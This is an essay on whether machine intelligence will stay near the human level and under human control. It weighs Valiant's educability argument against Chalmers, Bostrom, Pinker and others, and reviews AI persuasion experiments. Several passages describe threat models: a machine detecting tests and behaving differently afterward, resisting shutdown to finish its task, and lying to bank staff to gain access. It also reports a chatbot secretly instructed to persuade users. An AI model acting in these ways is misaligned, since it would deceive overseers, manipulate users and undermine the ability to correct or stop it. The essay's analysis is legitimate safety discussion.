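Valiant's first reason for thinking that people would stay in charge is that machines will use processes that people understand. He told Carroll that machines will use "the same processes we do, I believe". In his view, understanding these processes gives people a scientific basis for dealing with the machines.

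An engineer who knows that a system learns from examples also knows, before anyone switches it on, that it will improve with more data, that each further reduction in its errors will take more effort than the last, and that she shouldn't trust it on cases unlike those in its training. She can act on this without looking inside the system. This knowledge gives her less reason to expect, as Valiant put it to Kawasaki, that "some monster is going to emerge".

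Understanding how a machine learns, however, doesn't mean understanding the rule it produces. A learner that studies flowers might produce the rule "six petals and no thorns", which any botanist can read and criticise. But Valiant explained to Carroll that the form of the rule depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm trains a deep neural network, the rule is that network. A botanist who understood how the network was trained still couldn't tell from its millions of numbers how it would classify a tulip.

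Valiant draws a closely related distinction between "theoryful" and "theoryless" tasks. A task is theoryful if people have a good theory of it from which their predictions follow, as they do in physics. Most everyday skills are theoryless. People produce flowing sentences without being able to state the rules they follow, and he says the same of ChatGPT. Such skills are useful and work well on average, but nobody can say exactly what they consist of. On his account, people can't characterise some of the most impressive things that machines do. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that we will understand what machines are doing, unless understanding means only knowing how they were trained.

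It is also unclear why a shared process should be reassuring. People all learn, reason and take instruction in the same ways, and they still deceive, rob and invade one another. A swindler's victim can know how people think in general without knowing what the swindler is planning. Valiant named mankind as the greater threat to human survival, and a machine that works as people do would resemble that threat.

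This doubt concerns control, and it would survive even a proof that machines can never be abler than people.

### The comparison with chemistry and drug testing

Valiant compares AI to chemistry, a dangerous science that people understand only in part. Chemists know roughly what they do and don't know, and this gives them some control over what goes wrong. He thinks people will have the same kind of partial understanding and control of AI.

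Valiant's more specific example is the pharmaceutical industry. Nobody can predict whether a new drug will succeed, so companies test it thoroughly before release. Nobody can be sure the tests are foolproof, and people sometimes make mistakes. Valiant expects AI to be similar, with people taking "common sense precautions". He is describing a procedure for coping with things nobody can foresee, so the comparison doesn't require anyone to be able to interpret the numbers in a neural network. This argument is better than the appeal to shared processes and doesn't depend on it.

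The mathematics of PAC learning shows how much such tests can establish. Suppose that a drug causes liver failure in more than a fraction ε of patients. By the same reasoning as for the lilies, the chance that *m* randomly chosen volunteers all escape it is less than e^(−εm). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than ε, a company needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

m ≥ (1/ε) ln 20 ≈ 3/ε.

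A trial in which 3,000 volunteers all stay well therefore supports a harm rate of at most about 1 in 1,000. If doctors then prescribe the drug to a million people, it could still harm 1,000 of them, even if researchers ran the trial well. By the same formula, three million tests of an AI system without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in a million. If people then used the system a billion times a day, it could fail a thousand times a day and still meet that standard.

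When tests miss a drug's harms, doctors report the injuries and a regulator withdraws the product. People could correct most AI failures in a similar way. But if a failure led to loss of control, people could no longer correct or withdraw the system.

The formula also requires the test cases to be like later cases. A drug can't detect that it is in a trial, but an educable machine might detect that it is being tested, since it could learn what tests look like or read about them. It could then behave differently after the test.

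Drug tests protect the public because a regulator can keep a drug off the market until it passes. Valiant didn't tell Carroll who would decide that an AI system had failed its tests, or who would make its owners obey that decision. Chemistry has become safer partly through laws passed over many years in response to accidents. If AI is like chemistry, the comparison is a reason to build such institutions, but it doesn't show that they will be ready in time.

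### Who hands over control

The last step in the argument concerns control, which Valiant told Kawasaki people have to distinguish from other capabilities. For example, a program might plan railway timetables better than any human, but it doesn't run the railway until somebody connects it to the signals. In an October 2024 piece for Harvard's news site, Valiant said, "Computers will not take over the world just because they want to," and added that they would do so only if people allowed it.

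If this is right, it could be enough to reassure us by itself, since even a machine far beyond human ability would need somebody to connect it to the signals. Valiant's earlier book also offered reassurance that didn't depend on a limit to machine ability. In the passage that On Memetics reproduced, he argued that living things are good at surviving because they have had billions of years of practice, and that people have no reason to give robots the same capability. Machines might then be cleverer than us in many ways without trying to survive at our expense. The blogger called this "especially naive". One reason to agree is that a machine may not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. If its task is to keep a railway running, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't do the task afterward.

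In his interview with Kawasaki, Valiant says it would be absurd to give control to a machine when we aren't sure what it will do to us. This is good advice, but people often do absurd things, especially when a competitor is already doing them. He also predicts that *if* we don't give a machine control, it will do things we understand. So part of the reassurance in step 5 depends on people following the advice in step 6.

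Valiant underestimated how much people would soon entrust to machines. In 2024 he told Carroll that even someone impressed with language models probably wouldn't get up in the morning and let one decide what to do that day. By August 2026 Claude was leading part of Anthropic's own research and development, though Anthropic's staff supervised that work, and delegating a task is very different from losing control of it.

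Valiant's claim depends on what it means to "allow" something. Suppose a machine lies to a bank's staff and they give it access to the accounts. If this counts as allowing it, his claim is true almost by definition but gives little comfort, because people can allow things by mistake. If it doesn't count, he is claiming that machines can't get control by trickery, and his own theory gives reasons to doubt that. In his summary of the book, he calls people "easy prey to those who seek to influence us", because they absorb information much better than they can evaluate it. A machine could take advantage of this even if it were no more able than a gifted con artist.

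The word "we" is just as ambiguous, because humanity doesn't make decisions as a body. One company or government can give a machine control over something millions of people depend on, and those people may never have had a say. Vinge's point about competition applies here, since one that holds back may lose to another that doesn't.

People could also hand power to machines gradually and voluntarily. In the mixed economy that Valiant expects, a firm might let a machine do its purchasing because the machine gets better prices, and its rivals would then have to do the same. If enough institutions made sensible choices like this, people could end up powerless without any machine taking power against their will.

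## Other arguments for a limit near the human level

Other writers have argued for a similar limit without mentioning educability. Machine ability could therefore level off near the human level even if Valiant is wrong about what sets humans apart.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He starts, as Valiant does, from Turing's universal machine, and holds that all thinking is computation. A more advanced mind might be faster than ours or hold more in memory, but people can make up for both with computers and other aids, so he concludes that there is no kind of thinking that only the advanced mind could do.

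Deutsch rejects the idea that some truths could be beyond us. He argues that if incomprehensible things could affect our world, they might be the real cause of anything, including what we think we have already explained. He considers believing in such things no better than believing in the supernatural.

Valiant needed a reason to think that people can do what machines can do, and Deutsch offers one. But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A patient person could work through a chess program by hand and make a grandmaster's moves without learning why they were good. Deutsch could say that understanding is also a computation, which a brain with enough extra memory and speed could perform. But a person with such a brain might be more like the machine than like anyone alive today.

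In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether learning has a threshold comparable to universality in computing. Hall also uses "universality" for a level of learning ability at which a program could improve itself without limit.

There are reasons to doubt that such a level exists. Every animal has a limit to what it can learn, and Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. For fifty years, AI programs meant to teach themselves kept stalling. A learner also has to favour some kinds of pattern over others. The learner in the lily example needed few flowers because it considered only conjunctions, so it could never have learned a rule of any other form.

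On the other side, Hall points out that Neanderthal technology barely changed for 100,000 years, while modern humans spread across the planet by inventing things. He thinks such a large difference needs a qualitative explanation. He finds it most compelling that science as a whole has no visible upper limit, even though individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, because colleagues with different assumptions can get past them. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines. Hall suspects that the average person alone falls just short of universality.

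He concludes that people could in theory learn whatever machines discover, and that machines "will differ quantitatively and not qualitatively" from humans. But he estimates that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could complete a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

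Machines that reached Hall's threshold could also improve themselves without limit, as in the scenario Good described. If Hall is right, people and machines would not differ in kind, but an intelligence explosion would be more likely. He expected the explosion to be slow, partly because the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That forecast has proved poor, given how much of Anthropic's research and development Claude now leads.

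### Pinker and the sped-up Einstein

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks there is no general ability in which machines could surpass humans. He argued this to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

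Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define general intelligence, but gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said and thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. In a year it would have the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak. If equally fast versions of von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself were added, and they could all talk to one another, little intellectual work would be left for the original humans except understanding and carrying out the results.

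Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional outside his own field. He gave the example of Einstein's belief that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and doubted that producing such advice in seconds would count as superintelligence. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, searching 1,000 times faster extends the search only to theories about ten digits longer, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

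Aaronson called this a "switcheroo", because the imagined machine already has Einstein's talent for going straight to promising theories and is also faster. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis, commenting on the exchange, imagined speeding up a conservative physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms, and getting thousands of mediocre papers. Davis doubted that anyone could know how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered.

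Pinker's best point is that science depends on experiments, and faster thinking would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. The need for experiments would slow machines down in medicine and much of physics. It matters less in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its own work without a laboratory.

None of these arguments establishes a limit. Pinker himself says that an artificial system can "duplicate or exceed a natural one", and gadgets can keep improving. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, responds to the objection that intelligence has no single scale. It points out that size has no single scale either, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

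Aaronson argued that even if Pinker is right and every AI pursues a narrow goal, such as proving a theorem or writing a hit comedy, but does it better than the best humans, people would live in something like "a giant AI-run preschool or retirement home". AI systems have also turned out to be less narrow than Pinker expected. Pinker noted in 2022 that nobody used GPT-3, then a leading language model, to write legal briefs except to show off the program. According to a 2024 study that the AI Futures Project cites, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and they were using the same general-purpose models as programmers and doctors.

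### Chollet on intelligence and culture

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence Valiant rejected, argued against Good's feedback process in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of searching for a solution beats any other on average over all possible problems. He also argued that most intelligence lies in culture rather than in individuals. He said that people with extremely high IQs don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and that humans don't recursively improve themselves.

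Aaronson objected to the essay in *Quickies*. He called the theorem true but trivial because it concerns random problems. If heights were scattered at random over a map, no method of finding the highest point would beat checking every square. On real terrain, high ground is usually next to other high ground, so walking uphill works well. A mind only needs to be good at the problems the world contains, and the theorem doesn't limit how good it can be at those. In response to the essay's point about high IQs, Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

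The computer scientist Boaz Barak was more sympathetic to Chollet. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, citing the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he disagreed with Chollet about self-improvement, arguing that scientific advances do speed up further advances. Physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. Barak added that simulating a large population of average humans at high speed would accelerate discovery.

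That last remark turns Chollet's best argument against his own conclusion. If human achievement comes mostly from culture, it is a mistake to compare an individual machine with an individual person. Machines can read what humans have written, and thousands of copies can share what each one learns. The importance of culture explains why a lone genius achieves little, but it is no reason to think a society of machines would be similarly limited.

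Chollet has since pointed to a more specific human strength, which is that people build the ideas behind their creativity out of a few "atoms of meaning". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports this view in a keynote talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), and thinks that AI hasn't caught up in this respect. He may be right, but engineers can try to supply what machines lack, so this isn't an argument for a permanent limit.

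### Walsh: could people build past their own level?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, collects arguments against runaway growth. Two of them could support a limit near the human level, although Walsh doesn't argue for one. When he wrote the article, in the 2010s, he expected superhuman machines within thirty or forty years.

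Walsh points out that the universe has limits, such as the speed of light, and that complex systems have other limits that are not stated in any basic law. Among primates, for example, brain size predicts social group size, and researchers use this pattern to estimate that humans can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have a limit of this kind. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to it or that it must be far above us.

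The argument doesn't establish how high the limit is. Walsh's own example suggests that the limit moves. If a bigger brain allows a bigger social group, the limit on relationships depends on brain size, and engineers can build bigger machines. He also expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than the biological limits on brains.

No computer can solve an undecidable problem, and as Walsh says, even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster still. But these limits apply to people too. They mean that a superintelligent machine couldn't solve every problem, but they leave plenty of room for it to do better than people.

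Walsh also argues that humans may not be clever enough to build a machine more intelligent than they are, and that even if they do, that machine may not be clever enough to build a better one. People who expect an intelligence explosion often say that humans are special because we are clever enough to design new minds, but Walsh objects that this assumes the conclusion. He adds that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability. A student can learn algebra in a year, but learning how to learn better in general is slow and difficult for everyone.

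However, engineers have already built programs that surpass them in narrow fields. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and became better than any human by playing against itself. Its makers didn't need to know how to play that well. Similarly, evolution produced human intelligence without having any itself. These examples show that a maker doesn't have to understand an ability to produce it. But AlphaZero doesn't show that the same method would work for political judgement or raising children, because chess games have a clear result, which makes chess unusually easy to learn by trial and error.

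Walsh also warns against thinking that humans are special. Copernicus removed the earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed how little separates us from apes. Walsh uses this warning to argue against the idea that machine progress will take off once it passes the human level, but it counts just as much against the idea that progress will stop there.

### When the task sets the limit

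In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a version of the limit that experiments can test. They accept that machine capabilities will keep increasing indefinitely, but they think that in many real-world tasks chance limits how well a person or machine can do, and that trained people are already near that limit. Chess is an exception because it involves no chance and people calculate slowly.

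Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions must allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion.

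Narayanan still held the general view in July 2026. In his keynote he compared a "surprising number of tasks" to predicting the weather a year ahead, which chaos makes impossible. He said that in most other tasks, people's learning and tools hold them back, rather than their biology. Valiant could agree with that. But chaos rules out only the year-ahead forecast, and doesn't show whether people can improve forecasts a week ahead.

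Forecasting shows what is at stake. Researchers often grade a forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

and lower is better. The forecaster controls only the second part. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. When the first part is so much larger than the second, even a perfect forecaster beats a decent one by very little. This is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "irreducible error".

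How much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows, though. Suppose closer study showed that the candidate wins 95% of the time in two thirds of such elections and 20% of the time in the rest. She still wins 70% overall, but a forecaster who can tell the two groups apart scores about 0.085 instead of 0.21. A machine that noticed more than people do could reduce its error below what had looked like a hard limit. Some limits would remain. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on how far superior thinking can go, argues that there are ceilings on predicting the behaviour of the human brain, for instance.

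The AI Futures Project accepts that some error can't be eliminated but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. It points to the history of forecasting. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure forecasters' accuracy, and he later identified "superforecasters" who did better than the previous best. Around 2015 the forecasting site Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Someone estimating the human limit would have set it too low in 1980, based on professional pundits, and again in 2010, based on individual superforecasters.

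These are all contests between people, so they weaken the reason for the prediction but don't test the prediction. The group also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that forecasting may have little room left for improvement.

### Persuasion: machines against debaters and canvassers

There is much better evidence on persuasion. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, was roughly level with skilled humans, winning 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. By March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le had found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that leading models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

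A skilled human in conversation is a harder test than an advertisement, which can't answer back. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders who included competitive debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

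The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with a chat about something non-political, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
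| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The first two studies covered everyone but the canvassers, and none of the 275 people in them had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

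This result is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. They could include it in the allowance they make for limited patience. But then "near the human limit" would mean near what people could do if they typed hundreds of words a second, a limit no person can reach. The result better fits what Deutsch and Hall expected, which was that machines would differ from people in speed and capacity.

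The prediction is about people acting against their own interest, but people can change their minds about a policy without doing so. Another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tested the prediction a little more directly. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test, in which people could give up £20, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Their objection is even stronger when people can lose at most £1.

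The prediction survives as worded, but the reason given for it looks weak. If trained people were already about as persuasive as anyone could be, the AI shouldn't have beaten world champions by several points. Few ethics boards would approve a direct test, which would compare machines with skilled swindlers at talking people out of their savings.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new decision about donating some months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

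People in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people hadn't agreed to. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The secret version changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by about 21.

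This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60%. If the whole effect came from that 60%, it was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, for each person reached. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

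The experiment had no human persuaders, and no one in it was asked to act against their own interest, so it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It supports their broader view that ability and power are different, since a machine that can out-argue a world champion has little influence over people who are asking it for a recipe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, a claim that no such experiment could refute. A debater who pasted in the machine's replies would have done as well as the machine. But the debater would have contributed nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. People who always defer to a machine can match its performance without having much control over what it does.

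### The claim that machines can't reach the human level

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than any of these writers. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to run on a computer. They include human language among the things machines will never master. Since then, AI systems have held thousands of text conversations with strangers and changed more minds than champion debaters did. People who talked to Hackenburg's fundraising AI also found it more empathetic and enjoyable than the professional canvassers. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody can model a brain mathematically, but engineers built these systems without doing so.

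## The case that machines can go far beyond human ability

Even if no good argument limits machines to near the human level, the claim that they can go far beyond it needs its own support. The claim's most careful defender is Chalmers, who turned Good's paragraph about ultraintelligent machines into an argument whose premises an opponent can attack one at a time.

### Chalmers's argument in steps

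Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He then argues:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision stops the work.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too. Valiant would not object to this premise, since he thinks machines can do whatever humans can do, but he disagrees with Chalmers about the second.

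That premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, when Chalmers thought nobody was close to finding the right algorithms.

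The third premise is Good's feedback process. It relies on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no successor is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine. The first step is the same in both cases, so seeing one machine design a better one wouldn't show which case applied.

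Valiant would object that "100 times as intelligent" means nothing. Chalmers anticipates this objection and restates the argument so that it doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence. The new version requires only an ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and programming may be one. If programming ability grows in this way, and scientific ability tends to grow with it, then both will rise far above the human level.

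Chalmers also lists what could go wrong.

| Obstacle | What it would mean | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | Humans are already at or near the highest possible level | Little reason to believe it |
| Failure of takeoff | Higher levels exist, but people can't build anything that reaches them | Unlikely, given what people can already program |
| Diminishing returns | Each machine improves on the last by less and less | Perhaps the most serious of these first three |
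| Weak correlations | Machines improve at programming, say, but not at much else | An open question |
| Unused ability | A disaster, a shortage or a decision stops the process | Decisions are the likeliest obstacle of all |

He discussed the last obstacle with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would probably not prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first.

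Valiant's position depends on the first obstacle, a limit in intelligence space. Chalmers accepts that physics and computation must impose a limit somewhere, but he would be surprised if evolution had recently come close to it. He also doubts that humans are on a local peak, where every small change to the design makes it worse. He thinks minds can differ in so many ways that some small change would probably be an improvement. A designer can also jump to a quite different design, which evolution can't do.

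This is an argument from coincidence, and it fails if something connects the human level with the limit. For example, thousands of marathon runners all stop after 42 kilometres because the race ends there, not by coincidence. If educability were a complete capacity, with nothing further for a learner to gain, then every species that built a civilisation would be at the limit, and it would be no coincidence that humans were there too. Neither Valiant nor Chalmers has settled whether educability is complete in this sense, so Chalmers's argument is only as strong as the case against such a connection.

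### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three meanings of "far beyond human ability" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, summarises them.

- A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind does, but much faster. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein would be one.
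- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual. An example would be a million copies of a good engineer, each working on a different part of the same aircraft.
- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that humans, in practice, can't do at all. Bostrom explains it by comparison with animals. A chimpanzee can't follow a proof in geometry however slowly someone explains it, and a thousand chimpanzees would do no better.

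A human-level limit on educability would not exclude the first, because a machine that learns, takes instruction and chains its knowledge together a million times faster than a person still has only the three human abilities. It would not exclude the second either, because humanity is already a large collection of educable beings, and Valiant's explanation of civilisation depends on what such beings can do when they share what they know.

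That leaves quality superintelligence. The limit would exclude only a machine whose thoughts no human could ever follow, but Bostrom's definition is broader because it concerns what humans can do *in practice*. A calculation that would take a person 31,000 years with a pencil is impossible for her in practice, although she could do every step. So a machine might count as a quality superintelligence without doing anything that a person couldn't do given unlimited time and paper.

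Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could produce the others. A fast mind could use its extra centuries of thinking time to design a quality superintelligence. If he is right, machines that stay within Valiant's limit could build one, unless it is impossible. Valiant therefore can't base his case on the difficulty of building one, because the machines he allows might be much better than people at solving hard problems.

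Collective superintelligence has the best evidence against it of the three forms. *Superintelligence 5* points out that ten people looking for a fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, while one person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. One reader, commenting below the guide, estimated from lists of major advances that the number of advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, saying that no scientific community can absorb everything its members write. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene said that experiments in the field had gone from simple to "insanely hard" within a few years.

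Machines, too, would have only the harder discoveries left to make, but they might have less trouble absorbing one another's work. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher and critic of Bostrom, observes that people can compute far more than they can communicate, so most of what a person works out stays in her head. Computers can pass on their results about as fast as they produce them.

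### The argument from evolution

Chalmers says only that it would be surprising if evolution had brought us near a limit. Kaj Sotala makes a more detailed version of this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which lists several constraints that kept the human brain from growing. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's skull. Brains use a lot of energy, and neurons send signals slowly. As a brain grows, wiring takes up more and more of its volume, which leaves less for computation. The tiny channels that carry a neuron's signals are unreliable.

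These constraints, such as the width of a mother's pelvis, are unrelated to whether more intelligence would be useful or to the hardest problem a mind could solve. Sotala sees no obvious reason why the gains from intelligence should stop at the level our biology happens to allow.

Machines don't share these constraints. According to *Superintelligence 5*, electronic components can run ten million times faster than neurons, and their signals can travel about two million times faster. At that speed, a signal would cross a machine 300 kilometres wide in the time a neural signal takes to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Machines have their own problems with heat, power and wiring, but these don't become serious at the size of a skull.

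In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. Once a species can pass on what it learns, its culture changes much faster than its genes, so it will build cities and laboratories long before evolution makes it much cleverer. This fits Valiant's view that people had much the same inborn capacity long before they had science.

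But Valiant also guesses that educability is at least 300,000 years old. If so, evolution had a long time to improve on it before farming began, and perhaps it stopped because the benefits of more intelligence no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Sotala allows for something like this, saying that returns may have been diminishing all along. Brain size is also a poor guide to ability, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. So there is good reason to think machines can escape the constraints on brains, but much less basis for saying how far beyond human ability they would then get.

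### The comparison with chimpanzees

The most popular way to imagine how far machines could surpass humans is to compare humans with our nearest relatives. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, says that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have been to the moon, and the survival of wild chimpanzees depends largely on what humans decide to do with their forests.

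Sotala reports two conclusions that Yudkowsky drew from this. The first is that something about how the brain works must have improved along with its size, because evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly and would have got from apes to humans much sooner if size were enough. The second is that the change didn't require a brain thousands of times larger. If a fairly modest change led from cracking nuts to particle physics, another one might lead just as far again.

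A defender of Valiant or Deutsch can reply that our ancestors crossed a threshold that nobody can cross twice. A child who learns to read gains access to every book in her language, and no second step of the same kind gives her access to more. If becoming educable was like this, the comparison treats a unique event as the start of a trend.

This reply explains the size of the gap between chimpanzees and humans at least as well as Bostrom does. But differences above the threshold could still be large, just as one adult can learn far more from a library than another even though both can read.

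Some evidence about this comes from a study Sotala describes, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans since the 1970s. Everyone in the table below is well past any threshold for educability.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% in ability | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
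| Top quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

Ability seems to keep mattering up to the top of the human range, where people hold many more patents than others in the top 1%. The figures may exaggerate the effect, because schools offer more to children who test well and a small advantage can decide who gets a scarce job. They also cover only humans. Still, anyone who thinks that more ability makes little difference above the threshold has to explain the gap in patents.

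### What experts do, and how machines could do it better

Sotala asked how much better than humans a machine could become at learning, from limited data, which actions will achieve its goals. He found no theory of AI that could answer this, so he turned to research on human experts, which suggests that they depend on two skills.

One is pattern recognition. Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was much too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The fire had been in a basement he didn't know existed. He had learned from many earlier fires what a kitchen fire is like, and this one didn't fit, though at first he put his decision down to extrasensory perception.

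The other skill is mental simulation, which experts need when they don't recognise a situation. They imagine how it might have come about and what each possible action would lead to. Klein found that these simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. For example, one professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by thinking about inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. But he went wrong because the government closed unproductive plants more cautiously than it had said it would.

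Machines could improve on both, by looking for patterns in more data than anyone could read and by studying each example more thoroughly. Chess students learn a lot by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then working out why they were wrong, but this is too tiring to keep up for long. A machine with enough computing power could study everything it observes this way, so it might learn more than a person does from the same experience.

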